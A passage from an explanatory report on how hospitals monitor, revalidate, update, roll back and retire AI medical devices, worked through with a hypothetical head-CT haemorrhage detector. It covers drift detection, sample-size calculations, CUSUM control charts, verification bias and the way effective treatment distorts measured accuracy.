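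At the example hospital, any radiologist may disregard a flag, and the radiologist on duty may suspend the tool for the whole department at any hour without asking the manufacturer. Only the owner and the clinical director together may restart it, after seeing a written test result. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a fault that has disappeared without explanation can return. The rule fails if the duty radiologist does not know how to switch the tool off, or if the hospital waits for the next committee meeting to act on a crossed stop limit.

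### Scheduled checks and checks after a change

Scheduled revalidation finds slow changes that nobody has noticed, while event-driven revalidation is done after a known change and finds sudden losses sooner. If the example hospital relied on quarterly audits alone, a change just after one audit could go unchecked for three months. The hospital would scan about 300 patients with a haemorrhage in that time, and if sensitivity fell to 80% throughout, the device would fail to flag 30 more of them.

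The guidance and the known cases of lost accuracy point to these events as reasons for an extra check:

- a new version of the tool, a new threshold or a change to the system that delivers its results
- a new scanner, or new image-processing software or scan settings on an existing one
- for tools that read health records, a new laboratory test or a change of codes
- a new patient group, site or referral route, or a clear change in how common the condition is
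- a new use of the output, such as sending alerts to emergency doctors as well as radiologists
- a serious incident, a cluster of staff complaints, a safety notice from the manufacturer or a crossed limit

Some of these events begin outside radiology, so the owner may not hear of them. Purchasing, IT and laboratory staff should have to tell the owner before making a change that affects a listed device. The manufacturer needs to know as well. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Managing changes to medical devices after adoption* tells hospitals to inform the manufacturer of changes to their infrastructure, the target population or the device's recommended use, and notes that a change in use may require new approval.

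The check can omit parts of the acceptance test. For instance, if only the delivery system has changed, staff can rerun a batch of old scans and confirm that the results are identical and reach the right people.

### A scanner replacement

Suppose the hospital replaces one of its two scanners, which each handle half of the head CTs. It has no stored scans from the new machine to test the tool on, so for the first month it hides the tool's flags for that machine's scans from the radiologists and compares them with the radiologists' reports. Patients scanned there go without the tool's triage that month, which is a reason to keep the silent period short.

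| Result after one month | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 500 | 500 |
| Haemorrhages flagged | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False flags | 22 of 450 | 54 of 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 45% |

The two scanners together produce 166 flags, just above the warning limit of 160. In a slightly quieter month, the total would have looked normal even though false flags on the new machine had more than doubled. The plan therefore has to treat each scanner as a subgroup.

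The owner now looks for the cause, starting with the explanations that are easiest to rule out. The owner first checks whether the audit used the same method as before and whether the right images reached the tool in the right format, then looks for changes in the patients, in how staff work and in the tool itself. The medical physicist finds that the new scanner sends sharper-looking images than the manufacturer's instructions specify. The hospital sends the tool a smoother version of the same scans, and false flags on the new machine fall to 24 the next month. An investigation note records the evidence, the cause and the fix. Investigations often go wrong when staff change several things at once, because nobody can then tell which change worked.

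In the meantime, the owner and the clinical director must decide whether to let the tool continue, restrict it, suspend it or ask the manufacturer for an update. Here they restrict it to the old scanner until the fix has passed a retest. The Norwegian Directorate of Health also lists changing workflow and training, and phasing out or replacing the system, as possible corrective actions. If the hospital cannot correct the images, the next step might be to change the threshold or retrain the model, which raises further technical and legal questions.

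If a patient was harmed or nearly harmed, the hospital also reports the incident. UK hospitals use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme (Scottish NHS hospitals report to Health Facilities Scotland), and the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to report regardless of what the manufacturer does. The manufacturer needs the images and outputs from the incident to find the fault, so the hospital should save them before anyone reinstalls the software.

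### A new version from the manufacturer

A year later the manufacturer announces a new version. The hospital first asks what has changed, how the manufacturer tested it and whether the intended purpose is still the same. It then retests the tool locally. The College describes a department that updated its software for measuring lung nodules on CT and ran both versions on the same scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to alter follow-up. The department therefore could not treat the old and new measurements as interchangeable. The College does not say how many scans the audit covered or which version was right.

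The example hospital first runs the new version on its fixed test set, to which it has added scans from the new scanner. On the original 2,000 scans, the new version flags 188 of the 200 haemorrhages, while the old version flagged 180. This comparison is fairer than one between different months because the patients are the same. The Norwegian Directorate of Health recommends validating new versions on a fixed dataset and updating that dataset when needed. The hospital should also keep the test set from the manufacturer, which could otherwise tune the model to it.

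Next the new version runs silently beside the old one for a month. Clinicians continue to see only the old version's flags.

| Result on the same 1,000 scans | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 92 |
| False flags, out of 900 | 45 | 72 |
| Total flags | 135 | 164 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 56% |

The new version finds five haemorrhages that the old one missed and misses three that the old one found. Chance could easily explain the net gain of two, but not the rise in false flags. A radiologist should look at the three newly missed cases, since large bleeds would matter more than tiny ones. The department must then decide whether a probable small gain in sensitivity is worth nearly one more false flag a day. If the manufacturer hosts the software and switches every customer on the same date, the hospital may be unable to run the two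 versions side by side, so it should agree on advance notice and access to both versions in the purchase contract.

The hospital cannot learn from silent running how staff will respond to the new flags, so it releases the new version in stages, first on one scanner for two weeks and then on both. A hospital group could start with one site. Staging limits how many patients an undiscovered fault can affect, but radiologists will see flags from both versions for two weeks. Each flag should therefore show which version produced it.

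Before the switch, users get a short notice with the date, the reason for the change, the expected number of flags, any known weaknesses and the person to contact. Without this notice, radiologists who see more false flags may think the tool is broken.

The owner must also update the inventory and set a new baseline. The new version is expected to produce 164 flags each month, so it would exceed the old warning limit of 160 in most months, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A range of about 137 to 191 flags would suit the new version.

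### Rollback and retirement

Rollback means returning to the earlier version or to working without the tool. Before the release, the hospital decides which results would require rollback. It keeps the old version ready for an agreed period (three months, for example) and tests switching back to it. If results crossed a stop limit during the first stage, the hospital would return the first scanner to the old version that day. The owner then lists the scans that the faulty version processed and checks whether any patient needs to be reassessed.

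Sometimes the old version is unavailable, perhaps because the manufacturer withdrew it over a safety fault. Staff then need to know how to work without the tool. At the example hospital, radiologists would sort the list by clinical urgency and radiographers would phone them about any visible bleed. The College's case of the child shows how easily people stop doing such work themselves when they expect software to do it, so the hospital should practise working without the tool at least once a year.

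The process also needs a plan for retiring the tool. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Planning for managing legacy systems and decommissioning digital healthcare technologies* advises hospitals to agree on this plan at purchase. Once a manufacturer ends support, it stops post-market surveillance and no longer corrects faults or responds to changes in the data. If no manufacturer remains responsible, the hospital may take on the liability. Retiring the tool can also introduce risks, such as lost data or a gap before the replacement works.

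NHS organisations in England and Wales must follow DCB0160, a clinical risk standard for health software. When they retire a tool, they use the standard to consider the tool's replacement, the transfer of data and a clinical safety report. The hospital should also keep the audit results so that it can answer later questions about patients the tool assessed.

### The whole process on one page

The roles and intervals below suit the example hospital.

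| Step | Responsible role | Interval | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory | Owner | At installation and every change | Versions, exact dates, thresholds, scanners |
| Name owner and deputy | Clinical director | Before live use, then yearly | Page of names and duties |
| Acceptance test and silent month | Owner, radiologist, medical physicist | Before live use | Baseline report, fixed test set |
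| Write the monitoring plan | Owner; clinical director approves | Before live use and after each new baseline | Measures, schedule, subgroups, limits |
| Count flags, delays and unprocessed scans | Radiology IT | Monthly | Spreadsheet or dashboard |
| Audit against the reference standard | Radiologist | Quarterly and after listed events | Audit report, split by scanner |
| Investigate a warning | Owner, physicist, IT, manufacturer | Start within two working days | Investigation note |
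| Suspend the tool | Radiologist on duty | At once when a stop limit is crossed | Log entry; incident report if needed |
| Continue, restrict, restore or request an update | Owner and clinical director | After investigation or retest | Signed decision |
| Retest a new version and run it silently | Owner, radiologist | Every update | Comparison of versions |
| Release in stages and notify users | Owner, radiology IT | Two weeks on one scanner, then both | User notice, new baseline and limits |
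| Roll back | Radiologist on duty, radiology IT | When a release fails; practise yearly | Log entry, list of affected scans |
| Retire the tool | Clinical director, owner | When support ends or the tool no longer helps | Safety report, archived audits |

### Where the published guidance differs

All four sets of guidance say hospitals should monitor their own devices, but some call for retesting after an update more firmly than others.

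| Guidance | After an update | Numbers for schedules, samples or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists | Validate after any upgrade to the tool or the imaging system | Only the illustrative rise from 3% to 8% |
| AI and Digital Regulations Service | Assess the effect of the change together with the manufacturer | None |
| Norwegian Directorate of Health | Repeat validation, in full or in part, at every update or new version | None |
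| Joint Commission and CHAI | Arrange to hear of changes that might need an unplanned check | None |

The Norwegian rule is the safest of these, because a hospital often cannot tell from a manufacturer's description whether an update is minor. But when the Norwegian Directorate of Health set out a plan for further work in *Initiated*, it still had to clarify how to validate new versions of products already in use, and with what datasets.

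The advice also differs in legal force. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a hospital that only uses a device has no duties under UK device law when the device changes, but in England and Wales it must still comply with DCB0160. The US guidance is voluntary. CHAI (2026) has since published eight playbooks on putting it into practice, and the Joint Commission launched a certificate in June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certificate covers a hospital's governance and monitoring and does not validate individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey says it was the first health system to earn the certificate (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026).

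The lack of numerical limits is partly defensible, because a suitable limit depends on how common the condition is, how many scans the hospital does and what happens after a missed case. But the guidance could have included worked examples for common tools. A department without a statistician currently has to invent its own limits, and two hospitals with the same product may suspend it at very different levels of accuracy.

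### Can a small hospital do this?

A small hospital may be unable to run this process, even if a large teaching hospital could. CHCANYS, the association of community health centres in New York State, says its members' difficulties include limited IT, small compliance teams, staff turnover and little bargaining power with suppliers. The Norwegian Directorate of Health also named support for smaller providers as an unmet need.

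Hospitals with fewer patients have less of much of this work to do. A hospital with 100 head CTs a month would expect five or six disagreements between the tool and the radiologists, which one person could review in less than 20 minutes. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts targeted manual review where a hospital lacks the software for larger audits. The inventory, the list of roles and the limits fit on a few pages. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) has appendices on inventories, responsibilities and contract wording that could save some drafting.

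The small hospital sees only about 30 haemorrhages a quarter, too few to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%. It would do better to pool results with similar hospitals that use the same version, or to judge sensitivity once a year, while still examining every missed haemorrhage when it happens. It can also use another institution's evidence at installation. The Norwegian Directorate of Health allows a smaller local validation if another institution with similar patients, identical equipment and comparable protocols has already validated the system.

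Hospitals of any size can also vary the effort by risk. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest asking how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. They recommend checking tools that drive clinical decisions more often, checking administrative tools occasionally, and using existing quality and safety teams where possible. For software that measures bone age, a small hospital might review a few dozen cases each year and after each update. For the haemorrhage tool, it should keep the monthly count, the review of missed cases and the check after every update.

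Some steps take little enough work to keep for every device: the inventory entry, the named owner, the agreed way to switch it off and the rule that nobody installs an update without telling the owner. A hospital that cannot manage even these for a tool that affects urgent care should not install it.

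## What should be measured, and how many cases does it take?

A hospital can measure an AI medical device's inputs, its outputs, and how often the outputs are correct. Software can record inputs and outputs automatically for every patient. Measuring accuracy takes more work, because someone must establish which patients had the condition, and the hospital needs enough of those patients to tell a real decline in accuracy from chance variation.

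| Layer | Examples for the haemorrhage tool | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scanner, scan settings, patients' ages, statistical comparison of images | New equipment or new kinds of patient, soon after they appear | Whether the change matters to the tool |
| Outputs | Flags per month, spread of scores, overrides, agreement with radiologists | A broken connection, or a threshold that no longer suits the images | Missed haemorrhages, and errors that the tool and the radiologist share |
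| Accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity against the reference standard | Whether the tool still works | Small or recent declines, when confirmed cases are few |

### Monitoring inputs and outputs

Input monitoring compares recent scans or records with an earlier batch. The simplest version compares proportions, such as the share of scans from each scanner or the share of records without a laboratory result. To compare the images themselves, software first reduces each one to a list of numbers, often several hundred, and then measures how far apart the two batches of lists are. To test whether chance could explain the distance, it mixes the batches, splits them at random and measures again, perhaps 999 times. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one.

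Output monitoring tracks the tool's flags and scores, and what clinicians do with them. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests watching the flag rate and reporting times between full audits. The flag rate is a poor guide to missed cases, but a jump in it can show that the threshold no longer suits the images, as it did at the two London breast-screening services.

Overrides are easy to count, but the count alone doesn't explain why they happen. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tracked how often its clinicians left the most severe alerts of a decision-support tool unresolved. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a high rate could mean that clinicians had not seen the alerts, had not read them, or had read them and disagreed. Penda could rule out poor alerts as the main explanation only after its reviewers examined the alerts and found most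 of them to be of high quality.

Agreement with the radiologist has a similar weakness. A radiologist who sees the flag before reading the scan may follow it, so agreement can stay high even when both are wrong. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) compared a haemorrhage detector with other software instead of with people. According to a May 2026 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), five independent models read the same scan, and the more of them agree with the detector, the more confidence the radiologist can place in its result. The method needs no access to the detector's internal workings, which suits commercial products. In a test on 2,919 scans, it successfully sorted the detector's results by how much confidence they deserved. But agreement between models is still not a reference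 standard, because the detector and all five models may miss the same small bleeds if a new scanner blurs them.

### Do changes in the data predict a loss of accuracy?

A model's average performance may not reveal a change in the data it receives. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system near Toronto. The average AUC of a model that looks for 14 findings hardly moved during the first wave of COVID-19. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs did detect the arrival of COVID-19, though with a delay.

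The stable AUC is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. It is an average across 14 findings, so a decline in one may barely change it. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for single findings changed more. Also, software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and nobody checked whether it was as accurate on reports written during the pandemic as on others.

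The drift test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but missed increases in patients over 65 until they reached 30%, and the researchers could not explain why. The test also needed many images. It detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images in each batch, but with 500 its results stayed far from the alarm threshold. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

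*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that separates the two questions more clearly. The researchers tested two public chest X-ray models on images altered in 30 ways, such as by blurring, rotating or darkening them. One monitor checked the model's internal summary of each image, the list of numbers from which the model directly calculates its outputs, and another checked the outputs. The first raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the second in 52%. The researchers then ran six tests in which they altered the internal summaries in a way that, by construction, could not affect any output. The first monitor raised an alarm in all six and the second in none.

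The opposite failure occurred in a follow-up with two other models, in which the researchers deliberately shifted the outputs. The output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts, and the monitor of the internal summaries detected none. Changes in the output probabilities best predicted errors in the predicted risks, while changes in the internal summaries better predicted a loss of AUC. The alterations were artificial, and the two main models fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set beforehand, so readers can infer little about any hospital from the percentages. The six false leads, however, follow from the mathematics and do not depend on model quality.

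Input monitoring is therefore most useful for deciding when to check accuracy. Kore and colleagues recommend it for this purpose where labels are slow or expensive to obtain. It can also show that an audit sample has become unrepresentative. If a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month and women become the majority of its patients, the sample will no longer match the population. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals test for changed data and lost performance as separate hypotheses, each with a stated error rate. That seems right, since hospitals would have poor grounds for suspending a tool over an input alarm or skipping an audit because there was none.

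### How many confirmed cases does a hospital need?

Suppose the example hospital, which does 1,000 head CTs a month and confirms 100 haemorrhages, wants to know whether its tool's sensitivity is still 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to a given lower value. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of confirmed haemorrhages it needs is approximately:

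n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the expected sensitivity and p₁ is the lower one. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4, or 0.830. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 69 cases. A fall from 90% to 85% requires 253 cases. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

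With 69 haemorrhages, the hospital would expect the tool to miss about 7 if sensitivity were still 90% and about 14 if it were 80%. The alarm goes off at 12 misses. By exact calculation, this rule has a 4% risk of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, so a cautious hospital would wait for a few more cases.

The waiting time depends on how many confirmed cases arrive each month.

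| What the hospital checks | Confirmed cases per month | Time to detect a fall to 80% | Time to detect a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every head CT | 100 | Under 1 month | 2.5 months |
| A random 10% of head CTs | 10 | 7 months | 25 months |
| Every scan, for a subgroup with 5% of the haemorrhages | 5 | 14 months | 4 years |
| Every scan, for a condition present in 2 of 1,000 | 2 | 3 years | 10.5 years |

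A quarterly audit of every scan, with about 300 haemorrhages, is just large enough to find a fall to 85%. With a 10% sample, finding the same fall would take two years, and by then the manufacturer would probably have released another version.

Specificity is much easier to check because most patients do not have the condition. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 150 scans without a haemorrhage, which this hospital does in five days.

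For small subgroups and rare diseases, no statistical method fully makes up for the lack of cases. A hospital can still detect a fall in performance from 90% to 60% with about ten confirmed cases, but to detect smaller falls it has to pool results, as a small hospital does. Monitoring subgroups separately speeds up detection only if the chosen groups overlap with the affected one, according to *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023). A hospital that splits its results by age and sex could miss a problem confined to one scanner.

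Devices that give a percentage risk also need their calibration checked. In two of the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, calibration worsened before AUC did. The simplest check compares the expected number of events with the observed number. If 200 patients each receive a risk of 20%, about 40 should have the event, but chance could easily produce anything from 29 to 51. A hospital that counted 30 could not yet conclude that the score overestimates risk.

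### Why repeated testing needs a control chart

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one test. If a hospital repeats the test every month on new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). If it tests ten separate subgroups, each with the same 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given month is 40%, and staff would soon stop investigating the alarms.

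Making the test stricter by dividing the 5% by 12 keeps the yearly risk at about 5%, but the number of haemorrhages needed to detect a fall to 80% rises from 69 to about 128.

Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, deal with this more directly. The hospital plots a measurement over time against a limit, which it sets according to how often it is willing to investigate a false alarm. For example, each month it could plot how many of 100 haemorrhages the tool missed, and raise an alarm at 19. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% would reach that limit by chance about once in 18 years. But this chart uses only one month's results at a time, so it can be slow to detect a modest decline. If sensitivity fell to 85%, it would take about six months on average to raise an alarm.

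The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each month afresh:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Sₜ is the running total after month t, xₜ is the number of haemorrhages missed that month, and k is an allowance. The total starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of good months doesn't hide a later decline. The hospital raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, h.

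To look for a fall from 90% to 85%, the hospital sets k at 12.5, halfway between the 10 misses it expects now and the 15 it would expect after the fall. It sets h at 8. Suppose the next five months go like this:

| Month | Haemorrhages missed, out of 100 | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 + 11 − 12.5 = −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 0 + 14 − 12.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.5 + 16 − 12.5 | 5 |
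| 4 | 13 | 5 + 13 − 12.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 18 | 5.5 + 18 − 12.5 | 11 (alarm) |

No month reached 19 misses, so the simpler chart would not have raised an alarm. With these settings the CUSUM also gives a false alarm about once in 18 years, but on average it detects a fall to 85% in about four months instead of six. It detects a fall to 80% in one or two months.

The calculation above assumes exactly 100 haemorrhages each month. If the number varies, the hospital can instead update the total after every patient. Feng and colleagues do this by adding up the shortfall in predictive value and taking the largest total over all possible starting dates. They set the limit so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays below a chosen figure.

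### When the truth arrives late, or never

All of this assumes that the hospital soon learns who had the condition. For a head CT, it has the radiologist's report, usually the same day. In breast screening, a cancer that the tool missed may not be found for a year or two. A hospital that needs three months to collect enough cancers and must wait a year for each outcome gets its result after 15 months. Until then, it has only the tool's inputs and outputs and the radiologists' opinions.

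Hospitals can save reading time by having software extract the diagnosis from the written report. When the condition is uncommon, small errors in this step can greatly distort the tool's measured sensitivity. Suppose the software wrongly labels 2% of the 900 normal head CTs as haemorrhages. That adds 18 false haemorrhages, and the tool will correctly leave about 17 of them unflagged. Its sensitivity will appear to be 77% (91 of 118) although it is 90%. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (2025) cites even higher mislabelling rates, up to 10%, for older extraction methods. A radiologist who reviews every disagreement between the tool and the report, as at the example hospital, would catch these errors.

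The Royal College of Radiologists accepts unreviewed labels for detecting change over time if the labelling method stays the same, because a constant error affects every month equally. But a new report template or a new group of patients can change how well the labelling software reads reports, and the device would then appear to get worse when it had not. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run AI systems, concludes that they must check the mechanism that generates the labels as well as the model. Some newer statistical methods combine many automatic labels with a few reliable ones. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists one from 2026, called PPRM, that uses both kinds to bound a model's running error rate.

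### Checking only the flagged cases

The College's simplest audit reviews only the scans the tool flagged. This measures positive predictive value with little work, but it provides almost no information about sensitivity. If the haemorrhage tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would flag 80 haemorrhages and 45 normal scans, and its positive predictive value would fall only from 67% to 64%. The ten extra missed haemorrhages would be among the unflagged scans, which this audit doesn't review.

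Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. It arises whenever a test's result affects who gets a definitive test, for example when only patients with a suspicious scan go on to have a biopsy. It can also affect sepsis scores. If an alert prompts doctors to order the blood tests that define sepsis, flagged patients are more likely to be diagnosed than equally ill unflagged patients, and the score looks more sensitive than it is.

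A random sample of unflagged cases corrects this if the hospital weights it properly. Suppose radiologists recheck all 135 flagged scans and a random tenth of the 865 unflagged ones. They should find 90 haemorrhages in the first group and about one in the second. Without weighting, the estimated sensitivity would be 99% (90 of 91). But because radiologists checked only a tenth of the unflagged scans, the one missed haemorrhage should count as ten, which gives the correct estimate of 90% (90 of 100). The hospital has rechecked about 220 scans instead of 1,000, but its monthly estimate will vary widely by chance. A sample with no missed haemorrhages would give 100%, and one with three would give 75%. The hospital would have to combine many months of results before drawing a conclusion.

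Whoever rechecks the scans should not see the tool's output. With this precaution, a random audit gives a fair measurement of devices that detect something already present, such as a haemorrhage or a tumour.

### How effective treatment makes a device look worse

A random audit is not enough for devices that predict events preventable by treatment. Suppose 100 patients on the wards would deteriorate if nobody acted on an alert. The device flags 80 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of them from deteriorating. The record then includes 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 flagged and 20 missed, so the device's apparent sensitivity is 40 out of 60, or 67%.

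| Situation | Flagged patients who deteriorated | Unflagged patients who deteriorated | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore the alerts | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Treatment saves 40 flagged patients | 40 | 20 | 80% | 67% |
| Better treatment saves 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| The device gets worse and staff ignore it | 70 | 30 | 70% | 70% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a hospital that moved from the second situation to the fourth would see sensitivity rise from 67% to 70% even though the device had got worse and 100 patients a month were deteriorating instead of 60.

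Lenert, Matheny and Walsh explained in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019) that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), Ansari, Baur and Admon took a published model that predicts deterioration and simulated extra treatment for the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUC appeared to fall from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions did not change. An AUC of 0.24 would normally mean that a model ranks patients almost backwards. That figure comes from the extreme case in which treatment is close to universal and always works, so no real hospital should expect it.

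The distortion can also run the other way. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the hypothetical example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain patients with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients do not get it, and they die. The prediction looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) works out when this happens, and finds that a model can keep its accuracy after deployment while harming patients, and that a drop in discrimination may be a sign of benefit. For such devices, stable accuracy is therefore no proof of safety. (Retraining a model on outcomes that it has already influenced causes further trouble, which belongs with the methods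 of updating.)

Ansari and colleagues show that negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay free of the event, needs no correction for this distortion if the device influences care only through its alerts. Unflagged patients then have the same outcomes as they would without the device. In the table, the number of unflagged patients who deteriorated stays at 20 until the device itself gets worse. Hospitals can easily track this count, but the count can mislead because it also rises when sicker patients arrive or when staff pay less attention to patients without an alert.

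### Withholding alerts from some patients

The most direct way to measure the device's true accuracy is to let it run silently for a random group of patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposed such a "hold-out" group mainly to provide clean data for updating, and noted that patients in the group lose any benefit of the alerts.

The harm from withholding alerts can be estimated for the example above. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 109 patients who would deteriorate without an alert. If the hospital withholds alerts from a random 10% of patients, about ten such patients enter the group each month, so detecting the fall takes 11 months. With alerts, treatment would have saved about 40 of the 109. Few ethics committees would agree to that for a device that staff already believe in. If the device does nothing for patients,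 withholding its alerts does no harm, but the hospital would need a trial to know this.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) treats the size of the holdout group as a trade-off, since a small group gives poor estimates and a large one denies the score to more people. It also rules out substituting patients who received a score but went untreated, because clinicians had reasons for not treating them.

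Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that hold-outs are generally necessary all the same. Their reasoning is that without one, a model updated on distorted data becomes less accurate for everybody, and this harm can go on accumulating. They compare three ways of choosing the group:

- Random selection of individuals gives the most representative data, but it normally means withholding scores without asking for consent.
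- Random selection of whole hospitals or areas gives everyone in one place the same care, at the price of differences between places. The chosen hospitals may also be unusual.
- Volunteers can consent, but they tend to differ from other patients, so the data may be biased and the group too small.

They also accept that some hold-outs would be wrong even with willing volunteers, if missing an alert could cause serious harm. This seems to exclude most sepsis and deterioration alerts, which the distortion affects most. The argument works better for slower decisions, such as whether to offer a statin to someone with a raised ten-year risk of heart disease, because the doctor has other chances to act.

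Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify ethically once clinicians rely on them as part of standard care. A silent period before the device goes live avoids this objection, and may be the only time a hospital can measure a predictive device without distortion. After the device goes live, trials that randomise whole units can measure its effect on patients, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

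### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

The alternative is to leave care alone and correct the figures afterwards. Ansari and colleagues' correction for sensitivity amounts to adding the prevented events back in:

True sensitivity = 1 − missed events ÷ (observed events + prevented events)

For the ward example this gives 1 − 20 ÷ (60 + 40), or 80%. Nobody can count prevented events, so the hospital must estimate them from how many extra patients were treated because of the device and how well the treatment works. If alerts led to treatment for 160 more patients and treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 25 percentage points, the extra treatment prevented about 40 events. In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, while the uncorrected sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms once the treatment rate had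 risen by 16 percentage points.

The result is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital assumed that treatment lowered risk by 15 points instead of 25, it would calculate a sensitivity of 76%, and if it assumed 35 points, it would calculate 83%. Those errors are smaller than the distortion the method removes, but large enough to hide a modest decline. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, often for reasons that aren't in the record, and no test on the data can confirm that the analysis has allowed for this. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, whereas many ward scores update every few minutes.

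Feng and colleagues instead build the correction into the CUSUM chart. Their example is a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, where doctors can respond to a high-risk prediction by booking an early follow-up appointment. If four in every five high-risk patients get an appointment, the fifth is counted five times, to represent the other four as well. This fails if every high-risk patient gets an appointment, because nobody is left to count. That becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate and doctors trust it more.

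Simulations compared six corrected charts and one uncorrected chart. The uncorrected chart raised an alarm fastest when accuracy fell for all patients, but was among the slowest in some other situations. The best corrected charts checked for overconfident risk predictions in any subgroup instead of tracking average predictive values. Assigning the appointments at random, which would remove the distortion at its source, sped up detection only in some situations. An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), explains why checking predicted risks can work well. A hospital can compare predicted and observed risks among similar untreated patients without modelling the treatment decision if the record contains everything that influenced that decision, or if the unrecorded influences stay constant over time.

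Ansari and colleagues object that these charts lose power as clinicians trust the model more, which is when the distortion is greatest, and that the charts show whether performance has changed but not by how much. The objection is fair, though their own method has been tested only in simulations too. A 2024 review by Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found little evidence from working hospitals for monitoring methods in general. A hospital with a deterioration score would do best to record who received treatment after an alert, track events among unflagged patients, and report corrected sensitivity as a range. It should not retrain or drop the score because of a fall in uncorrected sensitivity.

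## When performance has fallen, what should be changed and how is the change tested?

Measured performance can fall even when the model does not need changing. The tool may be receiving badly prepared images, staff may be using its output for decisions it was not built for, or the audit's counting method may have changed. Retraining would fix none of these problems and could introduce new errors. The hospital should find the cause, make the smallest change that fixes it, and test that change before patients depend on it.

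### Repair before retraining

Badly prepared images can make a sound model look poor. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) took a model trained on hospital ultrasound images and tested it on images of 18 patients from a $1,350 handheld probe. Its average error was 2.3 mm on hospital images and 16 mm on the handheld ones. When they squeezed the handheld images into the model's input format without keeping their proportions, the error was 49 mm.

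Part of the remaining 16 mm came from the reference standard, which was a separate scan on a hospital machine. For ten patients, the sonographer had also measured the head on the handheld image. The model's measurements were about 8 mm lower than the sonographer's on average, and lower in all ten cases. Applying the same correction to every model measurement cut the disagreement to 3.5 mm.

After the example hospital replaced a scanner, smoother images removed most of the new machine's extra false flags. Raising the threshold for that machine until specificity rose from 88% back to 95% would have been the wrong remedy. If the scores of patients with and without a haemorrhage follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity would have dropped from 90% to about 79%, and the tool would have missed five or six more haemorrhages a month on that scanner.

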